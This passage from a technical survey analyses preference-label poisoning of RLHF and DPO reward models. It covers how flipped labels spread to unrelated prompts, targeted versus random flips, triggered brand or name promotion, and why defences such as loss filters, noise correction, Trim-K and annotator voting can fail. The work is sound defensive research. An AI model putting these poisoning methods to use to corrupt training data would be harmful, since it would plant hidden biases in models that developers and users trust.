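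This complicates any measure of distance based on wording. The damage spread between "2025" and "2026" but not between "2023" and "2024", although each pair differs by one digit. The spread depends on the distinction that the model learned between poisoned and unpoisoned prompts. The damage also spread in similar tests with version numbers, but these are weaker evidence that the models learned an order. All the unpoisoned versions began with 0 and all the poisoned ones with 1, so the models could have learned the first digit alone.

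Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *GREAT* that poisoned comparisons based on varied examples of one emotional tone can affect how a model handles prompts that express that tone in new words.

False labels that target one quality of an answer can also affect others. Fu and colleagues compared the models' answers with those that annotators had preferred in HH-RLHF. A GPT-4o-mini judge rated the unpoisoned Qwen-1.5-14b's answers more helpful 58% of the time. After the model was trained to mention a name or topic when triggered, the figure was between 26% and 51%, depending on the name or topic. An answer that mentions Trump for no reason is almost necessarily less helpful, so the attack may have caused this drop directly. But the figure for harmlessness also fell, from 63% to between 30% and 58%. Phi-2, which the attack hardly affected, showed no overall decline.

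### Measuring the change at each distance

No published test appears to measure reward margins at all four distances. The following procedure is a synthesis of the designs above, and none of these papers used it in full. A developer flips k labels that favour a common feature, such as the mention of a brand, and trains several reward models with different seeds. They train a second set on the original labels and a third with k randomly chosen labels flipped. All the models then score the same test pairs, each made up of one answer with the feature and one without. For the n_d pairs at distance d, the change per false label is

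$$S(d)=\frac{1}{k\,n_d}\sum_{j\in d}\big(\bar m_j^{\text{poisoned}}-\bar m_j^{\text{clean}}\big)$$

where m_j is the score of the answer with the feature minus the score of the other, and the bar marks an average over seeds. Dividing every margin by the standard deviation of the clean margins makes results comparable between datasets. Plotting S(d) for the same prompt, paraphrases, the same topic and unrelated inputs shows how quickly the effect declines.

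The models with random flips give a baseline curve. If 100 labels favouring a brand shift preferences on unrelated pairs no more than 100 random flips do, the shift probably comes from label noise in general, not from what those labels favour. The random flips should also fall on comparisons about as close as the ones the attacker chose. When Wenbin Wu flipped the 30% of labels with the smallest margins, 40% of the smaller model's test preferences changed, compared with 23% when he flipped the 30% with the largest margins. Shi and colleagues also found that selecting flips by score gap matters, but their results seem to point the other way, because flips on large gaps did severe damage.

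A small average shift can reverse many preferences. Suppose a hypothetical chatbot receives 100,000 prompts, each with two candidate answers, and the clean margins at every distance are spread evenly between −1 and 1. If poisoning lowers every margin in a group by s, the preference reverses wherever the clean margin was between 0 and s, which is a fraction s/2 of the group.

| Distance | Prompts | Fall in margin | Share reversed | Preferences reversed |
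|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt | 10 | 1.00 | 50% | 5 |
| Paraphrase | 90 | 0.60 | 30% | 27 |
| Same topic | 900 | 0.20 | 10% | 90 |
| Unrelated | 99,000 | 0.02 | 1% | 990 |

Unrelated prompts account for 89% of the reversals, although their margins fell only a fiftieth as much as those for the original prompt. Each of these 990 comparisons was nearly a tie, so most of the reversals would do little harm individually. They matter more if they all favour the same brand or opinion, because a policy trained on the scores may learn that preference. A developer therefore needs to know both the average shift and the number of reversals.

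The same procedure would work for stored judgements, with the difference between two predicted ratings in place of the reward margin. It would show whether a reward model spreads a false label more widely than a nearest-neighbour system does on the same data.

### Batches and single labels

Almost all the evidence comes from batches of poisoned examples, from about 90 flipped labels to many thousands.

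The closest test of a single example concerns ordinary text instead of preference labels. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, taught language models one short text at a time and repeated the experiment for 1,320 texts. Each text ended in a keyword, such as a colour or a job. They then measured how much more probable the keyword had become after other prompts:

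$$S_{\text{prime}}=\text{average over test prompts of}\ \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword}\mid\text{prompt})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword}\mid\text{prompt})}$$

A value of 1 means no change. In one text, people associate joy with the colour vermilion. After learning this text, a model also used "vermilion" for sand, polluted water and human skin. The effect was much weaker, but still present, on prompts about other themes, such as countries or jobs. This is the clearest measurement of how the effect declines with distance, and it suggests that a change can spread across a whole topic with little effect on others.

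Surprising texts spread further. Training on a text usually affected the model's responses to other prompts if the model had previously given the text's keyword a probability below about 1 in 1,000, and had very little effect on them above that level. When Sun and colleagues taught a model two texts on different themes at once, each spread about as far as it had alone. The most unexpected false preference labels might also spread furthest, but this experiment involved no comparisons or rewards.

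A single text in this experiment also had far more weight than a single label normally would, because it replaced one of the eight examples in each training batch for 20 to 40 batches in a row. A comparison in a large preference dataset may appear only once.

Measuring the effect of one ordinary label is difficult because training itself is noisy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a false label changes a margin by 0.01, while different seeds make the same margin vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. For the change to equal two standard errors, the developer needs about

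$$n=\frac{8\times0.2^2}{0.01^2}=3{,}200$$

training runs with the false label and as many without it. Averaging over 500 test pairs at the same distance would reduce this to about seven runs of each kind if the noise in each pair were independent. It probably is not, because all the pairs depend on the same parameters. Using the same seed and order of data with and without the false label might remove some of the noise.

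Dividing the effect of a batch by its size takes less compute but can misstate the harm from the first flips. An average over a large batch understates that harm if the first flips do the most damage, as in the safety experiments by Shi and colleagues, and overstates it if an attack has little effect until it passes a threshold, as in Rando and Tramèr's policy training. Training on batches of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 similar labels would show which pattern applies, with most of the training runs going to the smallest batches.

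## Training methods and filters meant to resist false labels

A developer who suspects false labels can delete suspicious comparisons before training or change the training loss so that a false label has less effect. Both approaches depend on an assumption about how false labels differ from honest ones, for example that they occur at random or fit badly with the rest of the data. Many of these methods work when their assumption holds, but attackers choose which labels to flip, and some choices cause a defence to increase the effect of the false labels.

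### Filters and added noise

Wu and colleagues tried four defences, all designed for ordinary classification, against their promotion and demotion attacks. The simplest is a loss filter, in which the developer trains a reward model on all the data, deletes the comparisons with the highest loss, and trains a second model on the rest. Wu and colleagues deleted 1.5 times as many comparisons as the attacker was allowed to flip, a number that a real developer would have to guess.

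The filter works only if honest labels outnumber false ones wherever the two conflict. In the chatbot attack, the 90 or so flipped labels may have covered most of the comparisons that involved the target answer. The honest labels on that answer would then fit badly, and the filter would delete them first.

A loss filter also deletes honest labels from annotators with minority preferences. Suppose that 90% of annotators prefer informal answers to a certain kind of question and 10% prefer formal ones. A reward model that has learned this split assigns a loss of 0.11 to each majority label and 2.30 to each minority label. If the developer deletes the 10% of labels with the highest loss, all the minority labels are removed, and a second model trained on the rest learns that everyone prefers informal answers to that kind of question.

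A spectral filter looks for outliers in the texts instead of the losses. Wu and colleagues placed the winner's features before the loser's in each comparison, so a flipped label swaps the two halves. The filter finds the direction in which these features vary most and deletes the comparisons that lie furthest along it. This can catch injected text that looks unusual, but it may miss flipped labels, because a flip only swaps two ordinary answers. Meta-Sift, the third defence, is also meant to remove anomalous examples before the final training. It needs so many rounds of training and evaluation that Wu and colleagues could not run it on the language model.

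The fourth defence, ALIBI, comes from research on differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect a trained model. It adds random noise to every label and then uses Bayes' rule to estimate the original label from the noisy one and the model's own prediction. In a simplified version, the noise reverses 30% of labels. If the model gives answer A an 80% chance of being the preferred one and the noisy label favours B, the estimate for A becomes

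$$\frac{0.8\times0.3}{0.8\times0.3+0.2\times0.7}\approx 63\%$$

so the label weakens the model's belief without reversing it. In this version, changing one original label can alter the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. For ten labels the limit is already (7/3)¹⁰, or nearly 4,800, so the guarantee soon becomes useless against an attacker with many labels.

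ALIBI did best in most of the tests. On Amazon reviews with 10% of the labels flipped, it cut the success rate of promotion attacks from 100% to about 60%, and of demotion attacks to about 40%. The item that should have ranked last therefore still beat about 60% of the others. ALIBI also helped considerably in two of the three robot tests, but not in the third. In the Atari games, the loss filter was usually about as good as ALIBI, and the spectral filter was generally ineffective. For the chatbot, none of the three defences that Wu and colleagues could run made a significant difference, although the attacker had flipped only 0.3% of the labels.

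### Correcting for a known flip rate

If annotators reverse labels at random and the developer knows how often, the loss can be corrected exactly. Let m be the amount by which the labelled winner outscores the loser, and ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)) the usual loss. Suppose that each label is wrong with probability ε. The developer needs a corrected loss f whose average over these random errors equals the loss on the true label:

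$$(1-\varepsilon)f(m)+\varepsilon f(-m)=\ell(m)$$

The same equation must hold with −m in place of m, which covers the opposite true label. Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, and subtracting, gives

$$f(m)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}=\ell(m)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m$$

The last step uses the fact that flipping a label adds exactly m to the loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed this correction for DPO in 2024, according to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026).

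In the earlier example, 60 of 100 annotators prefer the longer answer. If 10% of the labels are reversed at random, the expected count is 58 to 42. The correction divides the lead of 16 by 1 − 2ε, or 0.8, which restores the original lead of 20.

Correcting the loss for false labels can increase the error when an attacker chooses which labels to flip. Suppose the attacker flips 20 labels that favoured longer answers, so that 40 labels now favour longer answers and 60 favour shorter ones. The developer, who knows the correct flip rate of 20%, divides the false lead of 20 by 0.6 and gets 33. The reward model then predicts that 67% of people prefer the shorter answer, compared with 60% without the correction.

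Flipping a label changes the corrected loss by m/(1 − 2ε) instead of m, where m is the score gap and ε is the error rate, so at a rate of 30% every flip counts 2.5 times as much. This extra weight cancels out when errors are random, because honest labels receive it too and the errors point in all directions, but it doesn't cancel out when flips are chosen to point the same way. The corrected loss also has no lower limit as m grows, so a network that can fit every label can keep reducing it by widening the score gaps, including those on false labels.

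### Discounting labels that fit badly

Another kind of loss allows each comparison its own corruption term, a number d_i that absorbs some of the conflict between the label and the model. Training chooses the d_i along with the model's parameters and pays a penalty for using them:

$$\min_{\theta,\,d}\ \sum_i\Big[\log\big(1+e^{-(m_i+d_i)}\big)+\lambda|d_i|\Big]$$

For a fixed model, the best d_i is zero if the model already gives the label a probability of at least 1 − λ. Otherwise, it is just large enough to raise the probability to that level. This limits the size of each label's gradient with respect to m to at most λ. In the ordinary loss, that size is σ(−m), which approaches 1 when the model strongly contradicts the label.

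The cap suits data in which nearly everyone agrees and a few labels are badly wrong. Where opinion is divided, it mostly suppresses the minority view. With λ at 0.3, a model trained on the 60–40 split on length predicts an 80% preference for longer answers. Flipping eleven labels changes the split to 49–51 and lowers the prediction to 29%. With ordinary training, the same flips would lower it only from 60% to 49%.

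Dr.DPO, an earlier method that Yang and colleagues used as a baseline, more sharply reduces the weight of comparisons that the model fits poorly. It weights each comparison in proportion to e^(−ℓ/β′), where ℓ is the comparison's loss. Yang and colleagues set β′ to 1, which makes the weight proportional to the probability that the model gives the label. A label given a probability of 90% therefore counts nine times as much as one given 10%. If the model starts to learn the attacker's labels, the honest labels that contradict them lose weight, which reinforces the error.

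### Training for the worst case

Instead of deciding which labels are false, a developer can consider every dataset within a certain distance of the recorded one and minimise the loss on the worst of them. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, apply this idea to shifts in the mix of user groups, in the wording of prompts and in the preferences themselves. Only the last part deals with false labels. It supposes that an adversary can flip each label with a probability of up to ρ. A flip adds m to the loss, so the adversary uses the full allowance when m is positive and none of it otherwise. The worst-case loss is

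$$\bar\ell(m)=\ell(m)+\rho\max(m,0)$$

This loss adds a multiple of m, which makes the model less confident in every label, whereas the noise correction subtracts a multiple of m and makes the model more confident. For a single comparison, the score gap that minimizes this loss is log((1 − ρ)/ρ) rather than infinity. With ρ at 0.1, the gap is 2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 90%.

In the length example, the same ρ lowers the predicted preference for longer answers from 60% to 54% before any attack. Five flips then eliminate the preference, half as many as under ordinary training. But the model continues to predict no preference until the sixteenth flip, when the preference reverses, whereas under ordinary training it reverses at the eleventh. The developer loses some of the signal from honest labels but makes the preference harder to reverse.

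Jian and Yang tested this part of TPO on its own with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They had the model complete short emotional texts, and a scoring model ranked the completions mainly by how much fear they expressed and partly by how much anger. They then flipped between 10% and 40% of the training labels, either at random or on the pairs with the largest score gaps, and measured accuracy on unaltered comparisons. Every method became less accurate as they flipped more labels.

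The noise correction did best against random flips, as expected from its derivation. In the same setting, TPO generally beat plain DPO and performed similarly to Dr.DPO. Against flips on large gaps, Dr.DPO did well at low poisoning rates, probably because the unflipped majority of labels still determined what the model learned, so the flipped labels fit the model badly. TPO did best at higher rates.

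The test favours the defences in two ways. Jian and Yang tuned each method's settings, including ρ, for accuracy on clean validation data, which a developer under attack may not have. The original labels also followed one scoring rule, so the data contained no honest disagreement that a defence could wrongly treat as an attack. The lowest rate tested, 10%, is far above the 0.3% that was enough to promote a single chatbot answer, and Jian and Yang did not test that kind of attack.

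TPO's robustness to label changes does not seem to reduce its accuracy much on honest data. With all three parts switched on, it was slightly more accurate than DPO on the unpoisoned version of the task (90.6% against 88.8%), although Jian and Yang found that setting ρ too high can reduce accuracy.

They also prove a convergence theorem for log-linear policies, but it offers little protection against poisoning. Under the theorem, the fitted parameters approach those that unlimited data would give, at a rate of roughly n^(−1/4), where n is the size of the smallest group. Halving the bound on the error therefore takes about 16 times as much data. If a tenth of the labels in that unlimited data are false, the parameters converge to values fitted to the false labels as well as the true ones.

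### Removing the comparisons whose flips would do most damage

In log-linear DPO, the size of the gradient shift from a flipped label depends only on how the two answers' features differ, not on which answer the label favours. A developer can therefore calculate how much a flip would shift the gradient for each comparison without knowing whether anyone has already flipped the label.

Yang and colleagues' method, Trim-K, ranks the comparisons by this length and deletes the top K, where K is the largest number of flips the developer thinks an attacker could make. A softer version keeps all the comparisons but gives the top K less weight, and the highest-ranked the least. In the main experiment, the weights ran from 0.09 for the first comparison to almost 1 at the cutoff. Both versions can include a penalty on the distance between the policy's parameters and those of the reference policy.

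Let S be the sum of the K longest shifts, δ the longest shift left after trimming, and N the number of comparisons. Whatever K labels the attacker flips, the average gradient differs from that of plain DPO on honest labels by at most

$$\frac{K\delta+S}{N}+\frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

The first term is the harm from deleting honest data, and the second is the effect of flipped labels that the trimming misses. Dividing both by the curvature of the loss gives a limit on how far the parameters can move, however long training lasts. The guarantee covers attackers who know about the defence, as long as K is not too low and the parameters stay within a bounded region.

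The same reasoning gives a limit of S/N for plain DPO with no defence. This is never higher than the limit for Trim-K, which includes S/N as one of its parts, so the formula does not establish that trimming is safer than doing nothing. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds do not rank the methods or predict which will do best against a particular attack.

### Ten methods against the same flips

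The main experiment used 160,000 training comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and fitted a log-linear policy to 384 features from a small frozen language model. Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels, choosing them at random, by the longest shifts, or with the greedy search from *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, which they used to steer the policy towards a target. The table gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a policy that plain DPO learned from the honest labels, averaged over held-out prompts with 100 candidate answers each, so lower values are better. WDPO and KLDPO are earlier worst-case methods, which allow for changes to the whole distribution of comparisons.

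| Method | No flips | Random | Longest shifts | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft trimming | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft trimming with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Noise correction | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
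| Dr.DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

The noise correction removed three quarters of the damage from random label flips. Under the targeted attack, however, the policy ended up almost four times as far from the honest policy with the correction as with no defence, even though Yang and colleagues had given the correction the true flip rate. Dr.DPO did just as badly against the targeted attack.

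Trim-K's best result is nearly guaranteed because the attack flips exactly the comparisons that Trim-K deletes. The remaining shortfall of 0.018 comes from discarding 30% of the data, and it is the same when Trim-K deletes those comparisons from data with no flipped labels. In the targeted attack, Trim-K deleted only 42% of the flipped labels, and trimming alone made the outcome worse.

The penalty accounts for most of the improvement against the targeted attack. Without trimming, it reduced the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding trimming reduced it only slightly more. This is partly because Yang and colleagues placed the target opposite the honest policy, with the reference policy exactly halfway between them, so a policy held near the reference can move only about halfway to the target. The target was 40.3 from the honest parameters, so the reference was about 20.2 from them. Trim-K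 with the penalty produced a policy 21.2 away, so by this measure the developer would have ended slightly closer to the honest policy by keeping the reference policy and skipping preference training.

The same penalty would help an attacker who wanted preference training to have as little effect as possible. WDPO and KLDPO have a related weakness. Their results barely change across columns, but they are about 0.09 from the honest policy even without an attack.

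Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack at lower rates on three datasets, with 6,000 training comparisons from each. When the attacker flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, the methods with the penalty stayed closer to the honest policy than plain DPO did. When the attacker flipped 5%, those methods ended up about two or more times as far from the honest policy as plain DPO on all three datasets. Yang and colleagues also switched off the penalty and searched for the best value of K under an attack that flipped 20% of the labels, using the honest policy as a guide. In 16 of 18 runs, the best choice was to trim nothing.

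All these policies are log-linear, so the results may not carry over to a language model trained in full, where a ranking made at the start can become outdated. The features in the main experiment were also coarse. In 35,256 comparisons, more than a fifth of the total, the two answers had identical features, so the label could not affect the policy.

### Tracing errors back to labels

The methods so far use only the suspect data. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, add a small set of comparisons that the developer trusts. They estimate how much each training comparison contributes to the reward model's errors on this set:

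$$I_i=-\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i$$

Here ∇ℓ_i is the gradient of the loss on training comparison i, ∇L_trusted is the gradient of the loss on the trusted set, and H is the Hessian, as in the linear theory. A positive value means that giving comparison i more weight would increase the loss on the trusted set. The detector flags every comparison whose value exceeds a threshold.

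To avoid inverting H, Min and colleagues used an approximation built from products of gradients. They also compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes while roughly preserving these products. For 15,000 comparisons, this cuts storage from about 2.4 terabytes to under 4 gigabytes. The whole calculation ran 2.5 times as fast as the earlier method it was based on.

The influence detector was tested on Llama-3-8B reward models trained on 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. In one experiment, 6.56% of the labels were flipped to favour longer answers. In another, 4.17% were flipped to favour sycophantic answers, which flatter the user or agree with them regardless of the facts. The trusted sets contained 2,629 comparisons in which the preferred answer was helpful and short, and 171 in which it was helpful and objective. The detector beat every baseline in both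 experiments, including GPT-4o and several standard outlier-detection methods.

Min and colleagues also ran it on the original dataset and asked people to check 100 of the flagged comparisons. The checkers judged 47 to be mislabelled. They would also dispute some labels picked at random, because honest annotators often disagree. If annotators agreed at the rate of InstructGPT's contractors, about 73%, a second person would dispute about 27 of 100 randomly picked labels.

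The detector can find only false labels that affect the reward model's errors on the trusted set. Min and colleagues knew which bias they had planted and built each trusted set to expose it. The detector would miss a false label about the drug in the earlier example, which appears in five comparisons, if the model's errors on the trusted set did not depend on the drug's weight. A developer who fears that someone will promote a particular answer needs trusted comparisons that bear on that answer, and there may be thousands of such answers to protect.

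Filtering with a trusted set also builds in the preferences of whoever chose the set. If the set favors short answers, training on labels from an annotator who sincerely likes detailed ones raises the reward model's loss on it, just as training on an attacker's labels would. Deleting the labels that raise this loss therefore removes the sincere annotator's view as well.

A false label can seem to have little influence once a network has memorised it, even though it has already changed the scores. The gradient ∇ℓ_i contains the factor σ(−m_i), which is one minus the probability that the model gives the label. If the network gives a false label a probability of 99%, the factor is only 0.01, compared with 0.3 for an honest label at 70%. A loss filter would miss the false label for the same reason. This is a realistic concern, since the neural network in Wu and colleagues' Amazon test fitted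 every training label.

Small attacks are hard to find even with a good detector. Suppose a detector catches 80% of false labels and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones (both rates are invented). If 6.56% of 15,000 labels are flipped, it flags about 2,190 comparisons, of which about 790 (36%) are false. If 0.3% are flipped, it flags about 1,530, of which only 36 (about 2%) are false. To remove those 36, the developer can delete all the flagged comparisons, losing a tenth of the honest data, or pay people to read all 1,530 and guess which labels are honest.

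## Limiting the influence of each annotator

Trim-K, the influence detector and the other filters evaluate one comparison at a time, without using the annotator's identity. A developer who records who labelled each comparison can also limit how much any one person contributes. Wu and colleagues illustrate the risk with the full PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. If its 70 annotators split the roughly 330,000 question-answer pairs equally, each labelled about 4,700, and four malicious annotators could have poisoned nearly 6% of the data. That is more than the 3% Wang and colleagues needed to make a policy's answers longer.

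The four annotators would probably do less damage than this comparison suggests, because they could flip labels only on the pairs they received, whereas Wang and colleagues chose the most useful flips from the whole dataset. This restriction limits narrow attacks the most. If the 90 or so comparisons whose labels promoted a single chatbot answer had been divided randomly among 70 annotators, four of them would have received about five in total. A small pool of annotators therefore mainly helps attackers with broad aims, as long as the developer assigns the work at random.

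Wu and colleagues recommend recruiting many annotators who each label a small part of the data. With a cap of 500 labels per person, the same dataset would need 660 annotators, and poisoning 5% of it would take 33 dishonest people instead of four. They also recommend collecting many labels for each comparison and keeping the majority answer.

### Repeated labels

Suppose that a share q of annotators is malicious and that the developer assigns n annotators to each comparison independently and at random. The chance that attackers hold a majority of the labels is

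$$P_n=\sum_{j>n/2}\binom{n}{j}q^j(1-q)^{n-j}$$

When q is 10%, this chance falls from 10% with one label per comparison to 2.8% with three and 0.86% with five. To collect the extra labels, the developer has to pay three or five times as much per comparison or collect fewer comparisons.

Attackers often don't need a majority, because honest annotators disagree. If every comparison split annotators in the same proportion, the 73% agreement rate among InstructGPT's contractors would mean that about 84% of annotators preferred one answer and 16% the other. The table shows how often the recorded majority would favour the less popular answer if attackers always voted for it.

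| Labels per comparison | Attackers hold a majority | Wrong result, no attackers | Wrong result, 10% attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 16.4% | 24.7% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 7.2% | 15.3% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 3.4% | 10.1% |

The attackers add about eight percentage points of wrong results with one or three labels, and about seven with five. Repeated labelling removes most of the ordinary errors but little of the damage from the attack. This fits *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), which trained agents on people's real-time feedback. Voting across all the evaluators there worked as well as using only the 15 who scored best on cognitive tests, but the weaker evaluators were honest.

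The calculation also fails if the labels on a comparison are not independent. Suppose a data vendor gives each comparison to a single team, and 10% of the teams are corrupt. Attackers then control every label on 10% of the comparisons, however many labels the developer buys for each one.

Attackers have more influence if they can choose which comparisons they label than if comparisons are assigned at random. Suppose 100 annotators, ten of them malicious, label 10,000 comparisons three times each. The attackers give 3,000 of the labels, and two labels are enough for a majority, so they can decide 1,500 comparisons of their choice. Under random assignment they would hold a majority on about 280. If a share q of annotators is malicious and each comparison gets n labels, attackers who choose their tasks can decide a share 2qn/(n+1) of the comparisons, which here is 10% with one label, 15% with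 three and 16.7% with five. Repeated labelling therefore helps such attackers, because they can avoid comparisons on which they would be outvoted. Random assignment is impossible when users rate answers to their own prompts, as in *LLM Hypnosis*, where the attacker wrote the prompt and nobody else rated the answer.

### Medians and caps

A developer can also fit one reward model per annotator and combine the models. Suppose the models for four honest annotators give response length weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, so the average and median are both 0.35. Adding an attacker's model with a weight of 10 raises the average to 2.28 but the median only to 0.4. A larger weight from the attacker would raise the average further but leave the median at 0.4.

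The median gives no protection where honest judgements are missing. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, point out that a single malicious voter controls the median score of any item that no honest voter has rated. Their remedy is to pull every score towards a default of zero:

$$\hat z=\arg\min_z\left[\frac{z^2}{2L}+\sum_n|z-s_n|\right]$$

Here s_n is the score from voter n, and L caps each voter's influence. Each voter pulls the result towards their own score with the same strength, however extreme that score is. The pull towards zero grows as the result moves away from zero. Removing one voter therefore changes the result by at most L.

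When L is 0.1, one attacker who gives an unrated answer a score of 100 raises its overall score to 0.1, and three attackers raise it to 0.3. The same cap applies to honest voters, so ten of them must give an answer a score of 1 to raise its overall score to 1, and good answers with few ratings stay close to the default. The guarantee also covers only items that people score directly. A reward model fitted to the capped scores would still spread each small change to outputs that nobody had rated.

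Capping each person's share of the whole dataset is simpler but leaves rare features open to manipulation. In the earlier example of a drug that appears in five comparisons, an annotator with 1% of a large dataset could have labelled all five. A developer would also need a cap for each topic, which means deciding in advance what counts as a topic.

### Making honest labels the best strategy

Some annotators don't want to sabotage the system but would exaggerate their preferences if it brought the policy closer to their own taste. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) look for strategyproof training methods, under which no annotator can expect a better policy, by their own standards, from misreporting their preferences.

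They show that maximising average satisfaction is not strategyproof, using an example with two annotators and two features. The first annotator cares only about the first feature, with weights (1, 0), and the second cares only about the second feature, with weights (0, 1). Answer A has features (1/2, 1/2), and answer B has (3/4, 0). If both annotators report honestly, A gives an average satisfaction of 1/2 and B gives 3/8, so the policy chooses A. If the first annotator instead claims weights of (1, −1), A's apparent average falls to 1/4, B's stays at 3/8, and the policy switches to B. The first annotator's true satisfaction rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while the true average drops from 1/2 to 3/8.

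Taking the median can remove this incentive. If a third annotator shares the second one's taste, the median weight on the second feature is 1 whether the first annotator reports 0, −1 or −100. With averaging, the first annotator could still get the result they want by telling a large enough lie.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that one strategic annotator can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. But without further assumptions about the problem, every strategyproof method with k annotators achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction in the worst case. With ten annotators, that limit is 10%, and collecting more comparisons does not raise it.

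The proof treats policy training as an election. A classic result in voting theory is that a strategyproof rule either always follows one fixed voter or always chooses between the same two options. Following one annotator gives a poor outcome if all the others want the opposite, and the two fixed options may both be nearly worthless to everyone.

To get round this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the developer can adjust the average of each feature independently of the rest. Their method fits linear reward weights for each annotator and draws a confidence region around them. It then considers every median that weights from these regions could produce, and picks the policy whose worst result across those medians is best. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that

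$$\text{gain from lying}\lesssim\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},\qquad \text{loss of satisfaction}\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons per annotator. The numbers κ_i and κ* are large when an annotator's comparisons hardly vary in features that matter to the policy.

Quadrupling the number of annotators halves the first part of the loss but makes the second part four times as large, unless each annotator labels 16 times as many comparisons. This conflicts with Wu and colleagues' advice to give many people a little work each. Llama-2-7b represents an answer with 4,096 features, so even the roughly 4,700 labels from each PKU-SafeRLHF annotator amount to little more than one comparison per feature. The assumption about features is also strong, since a developer can't make answers much shorter and much more thorough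 at the same time.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that settle each query by a vote. These rules count only which answer each person prefers, so nobody gains by exaggerating how much they care. One such rule picks an annotator at random for each query and answers as that person would. Under the paper's linear assumptions, a single model that answers with suitable probabilities can reproduce the rule's average effect. The rule's worst case is poor, because a majority with a slight preference can outweigh a minority with a strong one. On four sets of real preferences, however, the rule lost only a limited part of the achievable satisfaction.

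Strategyproofness also doesn't stop people whose true aims are harmful. An annotator who works for a painkiller company wants the chatbot to recommend its brand and doesn't need to misreport that preference. If 10% of the annotators share this aim, the random rule lets them decide 10% of the answers. A median would usually prevent them from deciding answers, but it would do the same to any well-meaning group of that size.

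### Influence earned from a record

Recommender researchers also tried making raters earn their influence. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami describe the influence limiter, an algorithm they first published in 2007. Whenever someone rates an item, the system records how the rating changes the prediction for a target user. If the target user later rates the item, the system checks whether that change made the prediction more or less accurate. Raters gain credit for improvements and lose it for damage. The most harm a rater can do with their next rating equals their credit plus a starting allowance of c/n. An attacker with n fake accounts can therefore do total net damage of at most c, whatever share of the raters is honest.

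An attacker can build up credit with accurate ratings and then use it to make a false one count, but the harm to the target user can exceed the benefit of the accurate ratings by no more than the allowance. The limit covers only a rating's immediate effect on a prediction, and Resnick and Sami acknowledge that a rating may also mislead the system about later items.

New honest raters start with almost no influence, so the system ignores some of what they know. The information lost per rater grows with log(n/c). With c at 1, the system loses about twice as much information when it prepares for 10,000 fake accounts as when it prepares for 100. Resnick and Sami also prove that no algorithm with the same guarantee can avoid a loss of this order, because a well-informed rater at first looks much like a lucky guesser.

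Weighting raters by trust can give fake raters more influence if their ratings agree with one another. O'Donovan and Smyth, in *Is Trust Robust?*, scored each MovieLens user by how often that user's ratings, taken alone, correctly predicted other users' ratings. On genuine data, giving trusted users more weight cut the average prediction error by 22%. They then added fake profiles that all gave *Toy Story* the top rating. These profiles predicted one another's ratings of the film perfectly, so they earned more trust than real users. With an attack size of 15%, an ordinary nearest-neighbour system raised its prediction for the film by 0.8 points on the five-point scale, and trust weighting roughly doubled that shift. When they calculated trust only from predictions for genuine users, the shift fell to 0.2, but a real developer would not know which users were genuine. Calculating trust from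 100 randomly chosen profiles reduced the shift only to about 0.6.

Both designs compare a rating with something that happens later or that the attacker does not control. For example, a person who watches a recommended film can say afterwards whether they liked it. Most preference labels have no such follow-up, and asking another annotator only adds another opinion, which may come from an accomplice.

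A developer can supply part of the missing check by labelling some comparisons in-house. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) studies a manager who rates a few items personally and collects ratings of the rest from workers, many of whom may be dishonest. The manager wants to select nearly all the good items, with bad items making up at most a share ε of the selection. This requires the manager to rate about 1/(βε²) items, ignoring logarithmic factors, where β is the share of good items. That number does not depend on how many items or dishonest workers there are, but each worker has to rate eight times as many items if the share of honest workers halves.

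This result assumes that reliable workers and the manager judge quality the same way. When the labels are preferences, the manager's taste becomes the standard, as it does when a filter relies on a trusted set. The check also does little to identify annotators who rarely lie. If an annotator normally disagrees with the developer's labels 27% of the time and reverses 2% of their own labels to promote a product, their disagreement rate rises to only about 28%. With 200 check questions, chance alone would move the measured rate by about three points in either direction.

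### The cost to minority preferences

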